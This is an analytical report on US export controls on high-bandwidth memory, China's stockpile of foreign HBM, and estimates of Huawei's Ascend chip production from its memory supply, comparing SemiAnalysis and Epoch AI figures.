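*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), describes the rule as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E, but the rule's text covers HBM2E too. The difference is important for any estimate of China's supply. According to Asia Times, most Chinese buyers wanted HBM2E. If it had stayed legal, Samsung could have kept selling it to them in 2025.

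Most HBM comes from South Korea, but the rule also covers foreign products made with US technology. By default, the bureau refuses licences for companies with headquarters or a parent company in China and approves them for other companies that operate there.

Two smaller exceptions allow some loose stacks into China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, a US or allied company can send stacks to a packaging plant in China if a permitted chip designer bought them directly. The density must be below 3.3, which excludes HBM2E at the footprint above. A temporary general licence, valid until December 31, 2026, covers some manufacturing in China for customers elsewhere and some consumer electronics. China could therefore receive some HBM exports without any of that memory going into a Chinese AI chip.

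Memory inside a finished AI chip falls outside the HBM control. The bureau instead regulates the whole package as a processor, based mainly on its computing power. A stack attached only to its base die still counts as HBM.

### Changes up to December 2026

The control on loose stacks seems to have changed little in two years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended and clarified the December rule a month later, but the official text of the licence exception still cites only the original publication.

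The more important change concerned finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) introduced case-by-case reviews for certain chips sold to China. The bureau gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. To qualify, a chip needs a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000. Total processing performance is roughly the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. At the FP8 speeds given earlier, an H200 scores about 16,000 and a B200 about 40,000, so Blackwell does not qualify.

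Another rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It deals mainly with Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers, and its summary lists no change to the HBM control. Its data center restriction does not cover HBM stacks, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

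### What analysts could see before the rule

Memory makers did not regularly publish their HBM sales to China, so the main evidence came from the press. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024, *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*). The version in The Manila Times (2024) names Huawei and Baidu among the buyers and dates the increase in buying to early 2024. One unnamed source told Reuters that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

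That percentage is hard to interpret because, as Mobile World Live's *China stockpiling drives Samsung memory sales jump* notes, the source gave no figure for 2023. China might have bought 10% of Samsung's HBM that year, or 30%. Samsung's memory revenue rose 142% in the second quarter, but this included sales of every kind of memory to every country.

We can still use the 30% to estimate a rough quantity. Epoch AI puts the world HBM market at $6.0 billion for those six months. Assuming Samsung had 30 to 45% of that market, Chinese companies spent between $540 million and $810 million on its HBM. At $12 to $15 per GB, that would buy about 2.3 million to 4.2 million stacks of 16 GB.

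Trade statistics are of limited help. The international customs code for memory chips, 8542.32, groups HBM with ordinary DRAM and flash, though countries can add digits to divide the category further. Bernstein used Korean figures for HBM exports by region, but it is unclear whether the category used for those figures contains only HBM. Even a category limited to HBM would show only which country received the memory. That isn't enough to identify the user, because foreign companies own some of the packaging plants in China.

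Under US export controls, exporters must write the control number for HBM, 3A090.c, on their invoices. A US government notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), introduced another code for export filings. Both codes record how the law treats a shipment. They are not customs categories, so analysts cannot use them to look up HBM exports in ordinary trade statistics.

### How large the stockpile was

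Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including about 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance date. The remaining 1.6 million came from other suppliers or by other routes. Samsung had memory to sell, they explain, because it had won little business from Western accelerator designers.

The table converts these numbers into gigabytes and dollars at an assumed 16 GB per stack throughout. Epoch AI assumes this capacity for the December shipments because Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator has 64 GB of HBM2E in four stacks.

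| Source | Stacks | Memory | Value at $12–15 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, December 2024 | 7.0 million | 112 million GB | $1.3–1.7 billion |
| Samsung, other months | 4.4 million | 70 million GB | $0.8–1.1 billion |
| Other suppliers and routes | 1.6 million | 26 million GB | $0.3–0.4 billion |
| Total | 13.0 million | 208 million GB | $2.5–3.1 billion |

The total counts the HBM that China obtained, some of which Huawei was already using in accelerators before the controls began. It equals about 7 to 9% of the HBM that all makers shipped in 2025.

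The 4.4 million stacks from other months roughly fit the Reuters report. If Samsung sold 2.3 million to Chinese customers in the first half of 2024, that leaves about 2 million for the rest of the period. If it sold 4.2 million, almost nothing is left for July to November, when buyers were still expecting controls. In that case SemiAnalysis's total for Samsung is probably too low, or the 30% in the Reuters report is too high.

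Samsung could hardly have made 7 million stacks in a month. At eight layers each, they contain 56 million memory dies. If HBM2E dies are about as large as HBM3E dies, one wafer holds about 520 of them, and at a total yield of 50 to 70% the stacks would need 154,000 to 215,000 wafers. Samsung's entire HBM capacity in 2024 was about 130,000 wafers a month. Either Samsung sold a large amount from inventory, or it sold fewer than 7 million stacks in December. Sales from inventory are plausible because Samsung was short of Western customers. They would count toward December's revenue, but the wafers would have been made in earlier months.

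### Comparing the stockpile with unassigned supply

Epoch AI's residual, the HBM it cannot assign to Nvidia, Google, AMD or Amazon, provides another check. The residual was 36% of world supply in the last quarter of 2024, or $2.65 billion. In the next quarter it was 15%, or about $940 million. Epoch AI attributes much of the late-2024 residual to Chinese stockpiling and tests this against SemiAnalysis's figure for December:

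- 7 million stacks × 16 GB = 112 million GB
- 112 million GB × $12 per GB = $1.3 billion
- 112 million GB × $15 per GB = $1.7 billion

Samsung's December shipments would therefore explain between half and two-thirds of the residual. The two figures come from largely different evidence, since SemiAnalysis counted stacks and Epoch AI subtracted estimated use from an estimated market.

However, many other stack counts would fit equally well. At the same prices, $2.65 billion would buy 11 million to 14 million stacks, so the residual could cover 3 million stacks in December or 10 million. The residual also can't confirm the type of memory, because even if each stack held 24 GB, the December shipments would have been worth $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion, which is still less than the residual.

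The 36% residual is also only slightly above the average for the first three quarters of 2024, which was about 33% of supply. Chinese companies were already buying heavily then, so a high residual is expected, but the small rise at the end of the year is weak evidence of a sudden rush.

The residual's drop in early 2025 is more informative. The residual shrank by $1.7 billion while the whole market shrank by only $1.0 billion, which implies that the four US designers used more HBM even though makers sold less. If the remaining $940 million is the normal level without Chinese buying, Chinese companies spent about $1.7 billion in the last quarter of 2024. That is enough for 7 million to 9 million stacks, which would cover SemiAnalysis's December figure and some purchases in October and November.

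A shortage of packaging could have produced a similar pattern. The four designers used almost all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in both quarters, so they may have bought memory in late 2024 that they could not package until 2025. Epoch AI adjusts for memory that Nvidia had in storage at the end of 2025, but does not appear to make the same adjustment for the end of 2024. If so, stored memory would have raised the residual in the first of the two quarters and lowered it in the second, even without any Chinese purchases.

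Epoch AI may also have underestimated how much HBM Nvidia used in 2024, since Nvidia's reported payments to SK hynix alone nearly equal Epoch AI's estimate for all suppliers. But a modest error could not explain the whole change, because the residual for the late-2024 quarter would fall to 15% only if the four designers had used 31% more HBM than estimated.

The size of the market is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's estimate captures a jump in Samsung's sales to China only if Counterpoint's market shares reflect it. If Counterpoint missed part of the jump, the market and the residual were both larger than Epoch AI estimated.

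This evidence, along with Reuters's report of the buying months earlier, makes a Chinese stockpile of several million stacks very likely. The evidence for 7 million in one month is much weaker, and the 13 million figure is SemiAnalysis's estimate, which Epoch AI has not confirmed.

### What evidence remains

After the compliance date, Chinese AI chips had to use stockpiled memory, Chinese-made memory or whatever foreign memory still arrived. The usual sources contain little information about any of these.

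| Evidence | Before the controls | Since the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Memory makers' sales | Included Chinese purchases, though rarely as a separate figure | Include almost no loose stacks for Chinese AI chips |
| Korean export statistics | Could show a rise in shipments to China | Useful mainly for noticing unexpected shipments |
| Residual | Included Chinese stockpiling | Mostly other designers, stocks and error |
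| Teardowns | Could identify the foreign maker | Can also show when Chinese memory appears |
| Chinese makers' filings | Little HBM to report | Potentially the best guide to Chinese supply |

In a teardown, engineers open a package and examine its dies, whose markings and layout can identify the maker and the HBM generation. This is the most direct way to tell whether a Chinese accelerator contains memory from Samsung or a Chinese maker. But engineers cannot tell from one package how many others contain the same memory. When the memory was made also matters, because an accelerator sold in 2026 may contain a stack that Samsung made in 2024. Several packages from different months would show a change of supplier much more reliably than one.

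A filing from CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, could provide HBM quantities if it listed HBM separately. A total for all DRAM would not show how much was HBM, which is the same problem analysts have with SK hynix's accounts. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC had a record year in 2026, but that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Strong revenue at CXMT is therefore not evidence of a large HBM supply.

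Downing also reports that Huawei ships HBM it calls its own but does not name the manufacturer. An analyst can learn from Huawei's product specifications how much memory each chip has (m in the formula), but not who made the memory or how many chips Huawei built. For some older Ascend chips, even the memory specifications are uncertain, and Epoch AI relies on estimates from public reporting.

Distributors' accounts sometimes reveal trade that the memory makers' accounts do not. Patel and colleagues think some Samsung HBM still reached China after the controls began. They treat a return to normal revenue at the companies involved as a sign that this supply had stopped, though they do not rule out other sources. Revenue covers everything a distributor sells, so ordinary monthly changes could hide a small flow of HBM.

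No one outside the trade knows how much HBM has entered China illegally. An estimate should include smuggled HBM as a separate quantity with a range that starts at zero. Each million stacks of 16 GB would add 16 million GB, or about 8% of SemiAnalysis's estimated stockpile.

Official statements are better evidence that China was short of HBM than of how large the shortage was. When the bureau announced the rule, it said that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked the US during trade talks in 2025 to relax the HBM controls, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines. This suggests that memory was the more urgent problem, although governments also base their requests on what they think they can get.

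The controls also created some records that are far more accurate than public HBM figures, but analysts cannot see them. Under the licence exception, exporters that send stacks to certain packaging plants must compare the number sent with the number that comes back in finished chips. They must investigate any difference above 1% and report it to the bureau if they cannot explain it. Exporters keep these records for the bureau and do not have to publish them.

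### Foreign chips sold in China

HBM can still enter China legally inside foreign accelerators such as Nvidia's H200. An H200 sold in China adds to the computing power available there, but it counts toward Nvidia's production rather than that of Chinese companies.

Under the January 2026 rule, Nvidia could export up to one million H200s to China, according to Bloomberg. These would contain 141 million GB of HBM, about two-thirds as much as the whole estimated stockpile. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, or 128 GB if each holds 16 GB. An analyst who mistakenly added the H200s' memory to Huawei's supply would therefore overestimate Huawei's production by 1.1 million accelerators.

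Chips that Nvidia builds for China may also never arrive there. The memory in the H20s that Nvidia wrote down was already in finished packages, so Nvidia could not reuse it in other products, and Chinese designers had never had access to it. Permission to sell H200s does not guarantee sales, so an estimate of China's computing power should count them only when there is evidence that customers have received them.

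## Estimating Chinese AI chip production from its memory supply

To estimate how many AI chips Chinese companies build, an analyst has to add up their stockpiled, Chinese-made and smuggled HBM, then find another way to count chips that don't use HBM. Most of the public evidence is about Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, whose accelerators are called Ascend.

### Huawei's chips and their memory

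According to Epoch AI, Huawei's production in 2026 consists of three chips.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Type of memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | Eight stacks of foreign HBM | 3.2 TB per second |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | Probably not HBM | 1.6 TB per second |
| Ascend 950DT | 96 or 144 GB | Four stacks of HBM | 4 TB per second |

Huawei designed the 950PR and 950DT for different stages of running an AI model, though both have the same compute dies. The 950PR is for prefill, when the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. This takes a lot of arithmetic, and slower memory does less harm than in decode, the stage the 950DT is for. During decode, the chip writes the answer piece by piece and has to reread the model from memory each time, which takes a lot of bandwidth.

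Huawei has disclosed little about how it makes the 950PR's memory. Epoch AI thinks it resembles LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones, because its bandwidth is only half that of the 910C. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory also sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM. However, AllMind AI's *Huawei’s new AI chip find favour with ByteDance, Alibaba*, a summary of a Reuters story, gives the 950PR's price as 50,000 yuan (about $6,900), or 70,000 yuan "for an HBM premium". Some 950PRs may therefore have HBM, but this is weak evidence because the wording is ambiguous and comes from a summary.

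The 950DT comes in two capacities, so m, the memory per chip, depends on the version. Epoch AI concludes that the smaller version has four 8-layer stacks of 24 GB, while the larger has four 12-layer stacks of 36 GB. Huawei lists the same bandwidth for both, whereas a 144 GB chip with one faulty stack would have 108 GB and only 3 TB per second. Epoch AI assumes that all 950DTs in 2026 are the smaller version, because CXMT is more likely to be able to make 8-layer stacks.

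### What was left of the stockpile

Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's figure of 13 million foreign stacks and subtracts the memory that Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025:

1. 13 million stacks × 16 GB = 208 million GB
2. Huawei's 80% share = 166.4 million GB
3. 300,000 Ascend 910Bs × 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB = 97.3 million GB in working chips
4. 97.3 million GB ÷ 80% packaging yield = 121.6 million GB used
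5. 166.4 million GB − 121.6 million GB = 44.8 million GB left
6. 44.8 million GB × 80% packaging yield ÷ 128 GB = 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026

The result depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stockpile.

| Huawei's share | Memory left for 2026 | Ascend 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 million GB | 20,000 |
| 70% | 24 million GB | 150,000 |
| 80% | 45 million GB | 280,000 |
| 90% | 66 million GB | 410,000 |
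| 100% | 86 million GB | 540,000 |

Changing the share by ten percentage points changes the estimate by 130,000 chips, almost half of its central value. If the share were below about 58%, Huawei would not have had enough memory for the chips that Epoch AI thinks it had already built. The share could also be higher than 80%, since Patel and colleagues write that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei.

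An error in packaging yield has the same effect as an error in the share. The remaining memory is enough for 150,000 chips at a yield of 70% and 410,000 at 90%. The estimate is just as sensitive to the number of stacks. If China obtained 10 million stacks instead of 13 million, the remaining memory was enough for only 40,000 more 910Cs.

Another problem is that Epoch AI subtracts only chips built from late 2024 onwards, but Samsung sold some of the 13 million stacks earlier, and Huawei was already using them. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all of those chips used memory from the 13 million stacks, and all except the 910Cs were 910Bs, Huawei needed about 9.8 million of the 10.4 million stacks in its 80% share, at a yield of 80%. The remaining stacks are enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs,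 so the estimate of 280,000 could be much too high.

Epoch AI then raises its estimate to 430,000, because it thinks some of the 910Cs made in 2025 used smuggled HBM, which left more of the stockpile for 2026. Its evidence is the revenue of two Samsung distributors. It treats revenue above their normal level as sales of smuggled HBM, converts that revenue to gigabytes at $15 per GB, and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. Epoch AI calls this part highly speculative.

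The price may be the weakest assumption here. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual. If the distributors received $45 per GB instead of $15, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory, and smuggling would add 50,000 910Cs instead of 150,000.

### Memory from CXMT and XMC

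The second source is new HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025, and forecasts almost 30,000 of 350,000 a year later.

Multiplying 30,000 by twelve gives 360,000 wafers for 2026. Epoch AI reduces this to a quarter, or about 90,000, because 30,000 is the monthly rate at year-end and production takes five months. The chips completed in 2026 therefore come from wafers that CXMT started between about August 2025 and July 2026.

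From there, it takes only a few steps to get close to Epoch AI's final figure of 240,000 chips.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Memory on a wafer with 520 dies of 3 GB | 1,560 GB |
| Good memory per wafer at a total yield of 24.5% | 382 GB |
| CXMT's output from 90,000 wafers | 34.4 million GB |
| Huawei's 75% of that, plus XMC's output | 29.2 million GB |
| Memory in working chips at 80% packaging yield | 23.4 million GB |
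| Ascend 950DTs at 96 GB each | 244,000 |

The yield comes from Wang and colleagues, who assume that 35% of CXMT's dies work and 70% of its stacks survive assembly. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei, which accounts for almost 30,000 of the chips. The close match is partly luck, because the figure of 520 dies per wafer is for Samsung's HBM3E and the 80% packaging yield is for older Ascends.

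Timing has by far the largest effect. Without the two corrections, the table's final estimate would be about 975,000 chips. If Huawei used the 144 GB version throughout, it could build 163,000. If its share of CXMT's output were 65% instead of 75%, it could still build 215,000.

Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. At 16 GB per stack, that is 32 million GB, close to the 34.4 million GB above. Both figures start from SemiAnalysis's view of CXMT, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

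### CXMT's HBM in its filings and in the news

CXMT's filings show that its HBM business was small at the start of 2026. According to Wang and colleagues, about 99% of its 2025 revenue of $8.6 billion came from ordinary memory, leaving about $86 million for everything else. Even if all of that came from HBM sold at $15 per GB, CXMT sold less than 6 million GB, enough for about 36,000 910Cs. CXMT's listing prospectus does not mention HBM, although the company planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan on production lines and research.

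Ordinary DRAM is also extremely profitable. CXMT's gross margin was 89.53% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) puts CXMT's revenue for the quarter at $17.8 billion and reports that the company has signed long-term supply agreements with several large customers.

박 gives an average DRAM price of $1.90 per gigabit, or $15.20 per GB, which implies that CXMT sold about 1.2 billion GB. At roughly 300,000 wafers a month, that is 1,300 GB per wafer, compared with 382 GB for HBM. CXMT would have to charge about $50 per GB for HBM to earn as much from each wafer. Wang and colleagues still expect it to increase HBM production, partly because of government pressure to supply memory for Chinese AI chips.

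News from the second half of 2026 shows small-scale progress. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this stage as risk production, meaning trial runs before a process is fully proven, and says mass production could follow in 2027. In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months.

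Reuters' sources put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. The yield range includes the 24.5% in the table and would allow between 200,000 and 300,000 950DTs. But if the reported yield covers only the memory dies, and 30% of stacks then fail in assembly, the number of 950DTs falls to between 140,000 and 210,000.

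With a five-month production time, wafers that CXMT starts in November 2026 will not be in finished accelerators until about April 2027, so the new HBM3E production adds nothing to the 2026 total. The same production time means that the 240,000 950DTs need about 1.2 million 24 GB stacks from wafers that the two makers started by July. That is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' view in June that CXMT was still struggling to produce even 8-layer HBM3 reliably, and with Downing's report that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume.

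Huawei is selling the chip. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia. If these are the 144 GB version, they need at least 23 million GB, or most of the domestic HBM in Huawei's 2026 estimate. The article gives no delivery date. It also reports that Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing tight component supplies, which suggests that Huawei cannot make as many as it could sell.

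### Why an HBM count misses half of the chips

Epoch AI estimates 2026 production at 1.5 million Ascend chips. The table shows where their memory comes from and how much each group contributes. The last two columns are calculated from Epoch AI's totals and the chips' specifications.

| Chip and source of memory | Units | HBM in the chips | Share of computing capacity | Share of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
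| 950PR, without HBM | 750,000 | None | 43% | 31% |
| 910C, stockpile and 2025 smuggling | 430,000 | 55 million GB | 39% | 36% |
| 950DT, CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 23 million GB | 14% | 25% |
| 950DT, 2026 smuggling | 80,000 | 8 million GB | 5% | 8% |
| Total | 1.5 million | 86 million GB | 100% | 100% |

Even an estimate based on Huawei's exact HBM supply would count only 750,000 accelerators and miss the other 750,000. The missed chips account for less than half of the total computing capacity and an even smaller share of the memory bandwidth, because the 950PR has the slowest memory.

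We could not detect these chips by counting ordinary DRAM, because they use too little to stand out from the memory made for phones and computers. At an 80% packaging yield, making 750,000 units of the 950PR takes 120 million GB, which CXMT could produce in about nine days at its third-quarter rate. The wafer count also supports the view that few 950PRs have HBM. At 382 GB per wafer, CXMT would have needed 314,000 HBM wafers to supply them all, more than three times as many as were available for all chips in 2026.

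The number of 950PRs therefore comes instead from a March report by Reuters (2026) that Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 of them during the year, with mass production starting in April and full shipments in the second half. Half of Epoch AI's total is thus a company target that two unnamed people gave to reporters. The Wall Street Journal's report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends agrees with the total, but it too describes what Huawei hoped to do.

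Demand was high enough to make the target credible. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of the chips, and the price of the 950PR rose 20% within weeks, according to The Information. In September, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). None of these reports gives the number of chips delivered.

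The comparison with Nvidia depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The table uses Epoch AI's projection of 5.9 million Nvidia chips in 2026. That projection may be too low, which would make Huawei's percentages too high.

| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | All 1.5 million chips | 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 25% | 4% |
| Computing capacity | 4% | 0.5% |
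| Memory bandwidth | about 6% | 1.4% |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide only a twenty-fifth as much computing capacity, because the average Ascend has 0.6 times the computing power of an H100 and the average Nvidia chip has 3.9 times. The gap in bandwidth is smaller because Nvidia gets 2.7 times as much computing capacity as Huawei from each gigabyte of HBM, but slightly less bandwidth.

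More Chinese memory would narrow the gap in gigabytes much faster than the gap in computing capacity. If CXMT's HBM wafers reach 55,000 a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in computing capacity per gigabyte grows from 2.7 to 9 times. In 2028, Huawei would then produce about 1% of Nvidia's computing capacity if it used only Chinese HBM.

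Huawei's memory per chip could change again with its next models. The 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). A 2027 estimate that assumes 96 GB per chip all year could therefore become outdated.

### Why the forecasts disagreed

Public estimates of Huawei's 2025 Ascend production differed by a factor of four. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips. Three months later Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000 and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, though it relies on SemiAnalysis for much of its evidence about memory.

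Memory cannot explain this difference. Even if all 200,000 chips had been 910Cs, they would have used only 15% of the stockpile, so the disagreement must be mostly about logic dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. They also think that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make more than a million Ascend dies with a small part of its capacity. Kessler could have arrived at a much lower number by leaving out the TSMC dies and assuming a low yield at SMIC, but did not explain the calculation.

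Huawei's revenue supports the higher estimate of 805,000 chips. Wu reports in *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026* that Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025. That works out to $9,300 per chip if Huawei sold 805,000 chips, but $37,500 if it sold 200,000, which is about what Nvidia charges for a far more powerful B200. The estimate of 200,000 is therefore too low unless most of the revenue came from servers and networking.

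A third figure lies in between. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. This implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half the 653,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast. Bloomberg blamed US sanctions for Huawei's difficulties that year but did not say which component was missing.

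If Bloomberg was right about 2025, Huawei would have used less of the stockpile and entered 2026 with enough memory for about 590,000 910Cs instead of 280,000, which is very close to its reported target. The stockpile is enough for about 890,000 910Cs over the two years in either case, so the combined total is more reliable than the figure for either year.

The same Bloomberg article gives a target of up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line in 2026. Each 910C contains two dies, so 600,000 910Cs would use 1.2 million, leaving 400,000 for at most 400,000 other chips. The plan was therefore for at most a million accelerators, which does not confirm Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million units.

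Patel and colleagues expected production to fall in 2026, to around 300,000 chips if Huawei had no more foreign HBM. Epoch AI instead estimates that it nearly doubled. The two forecasts hardly differ on Chinese HBM, so the gap of about 1.2 million comes from other sources:

- The 750,000 950PRs account for about 60% of it. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei got around part of this problem by designing a chip only for prefill.
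- The 430,000 910Cs account for about a third. Patel and colleagues expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI thinks that Huawei still had some left.
- Smuggling in 2026 accounts for most of the rest.

Production of chips with HBM could still fall, as forecast. Epoch AI estimates production of 750,000 such chips in 2026, down from 800,000 in 2025, and the 2026 estimate would be lower if the stockpile was nearly empty.

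Huawei's expected revenue suggests that the total of 1.5 million may be too high. Wu reports that the company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. At $6,900 each, 750,000 950PRs would bring in $5.2 billion. If the 430,000 910Cs sold at the 2025 average of $9,300, they would add $4.0 billion. The remaining $2.8 billion would account for only 140,000 of the 320,000 950DTs in the total, at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes.

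The shortfall would fit the doubts about CXMT's HBM, but there are other explanations. The $20,000 price is a guess, and Huawei may use some chips in its own cloud business without recording a sale.

### Cambricon and other designers

Epoch AI lowers Huawei's assumed share of CXMT's HBM from 75% in 2026 to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028 because other Chinese companies are also increasing their AI chip production. These include Biren, Baidu, Alibaba and Cambricon, Huawei's best-known Chinese competitor. Patel and colleagues write that Cambricon's chip is popular with ByteDance.

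The memory that Epoch AI does not assign to Huawei gives a very rough idea of the other companies' output. Their 20% of the stockpile is 42 million GB. At 80% packaging yield, it could have supplied 260,000 accelerators with 128 GB or 520,000 with 64 GB, spread over several years. Their quarter of CXMT's 2026 output could supply another 72,000 accelerators with 96 GB. These figures depend heavily on Huawei's share. If Huawei received 90% of the stockpile rather than 80%, the other companies would have half as much of it.

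The memory shortage also affects Chinese chip designers. Reuters reports that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production. Wang and colleagues think that only Huawei, Cambricon and some start-ups are likely to adopt CXMT's HBM, and that Chinese designers would still prefer foreign HBM if they could get it.

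Some of those foreign stacks may arrive inside other products. Wang and colleagues describe companies shipping partly assembled modules to China, where someone removes the HBM and puts it into Chinese accelerators. An analyst who counted both the module as a foreign accelerator and the Chinese chip that reused its HBM would count the same memory twice.
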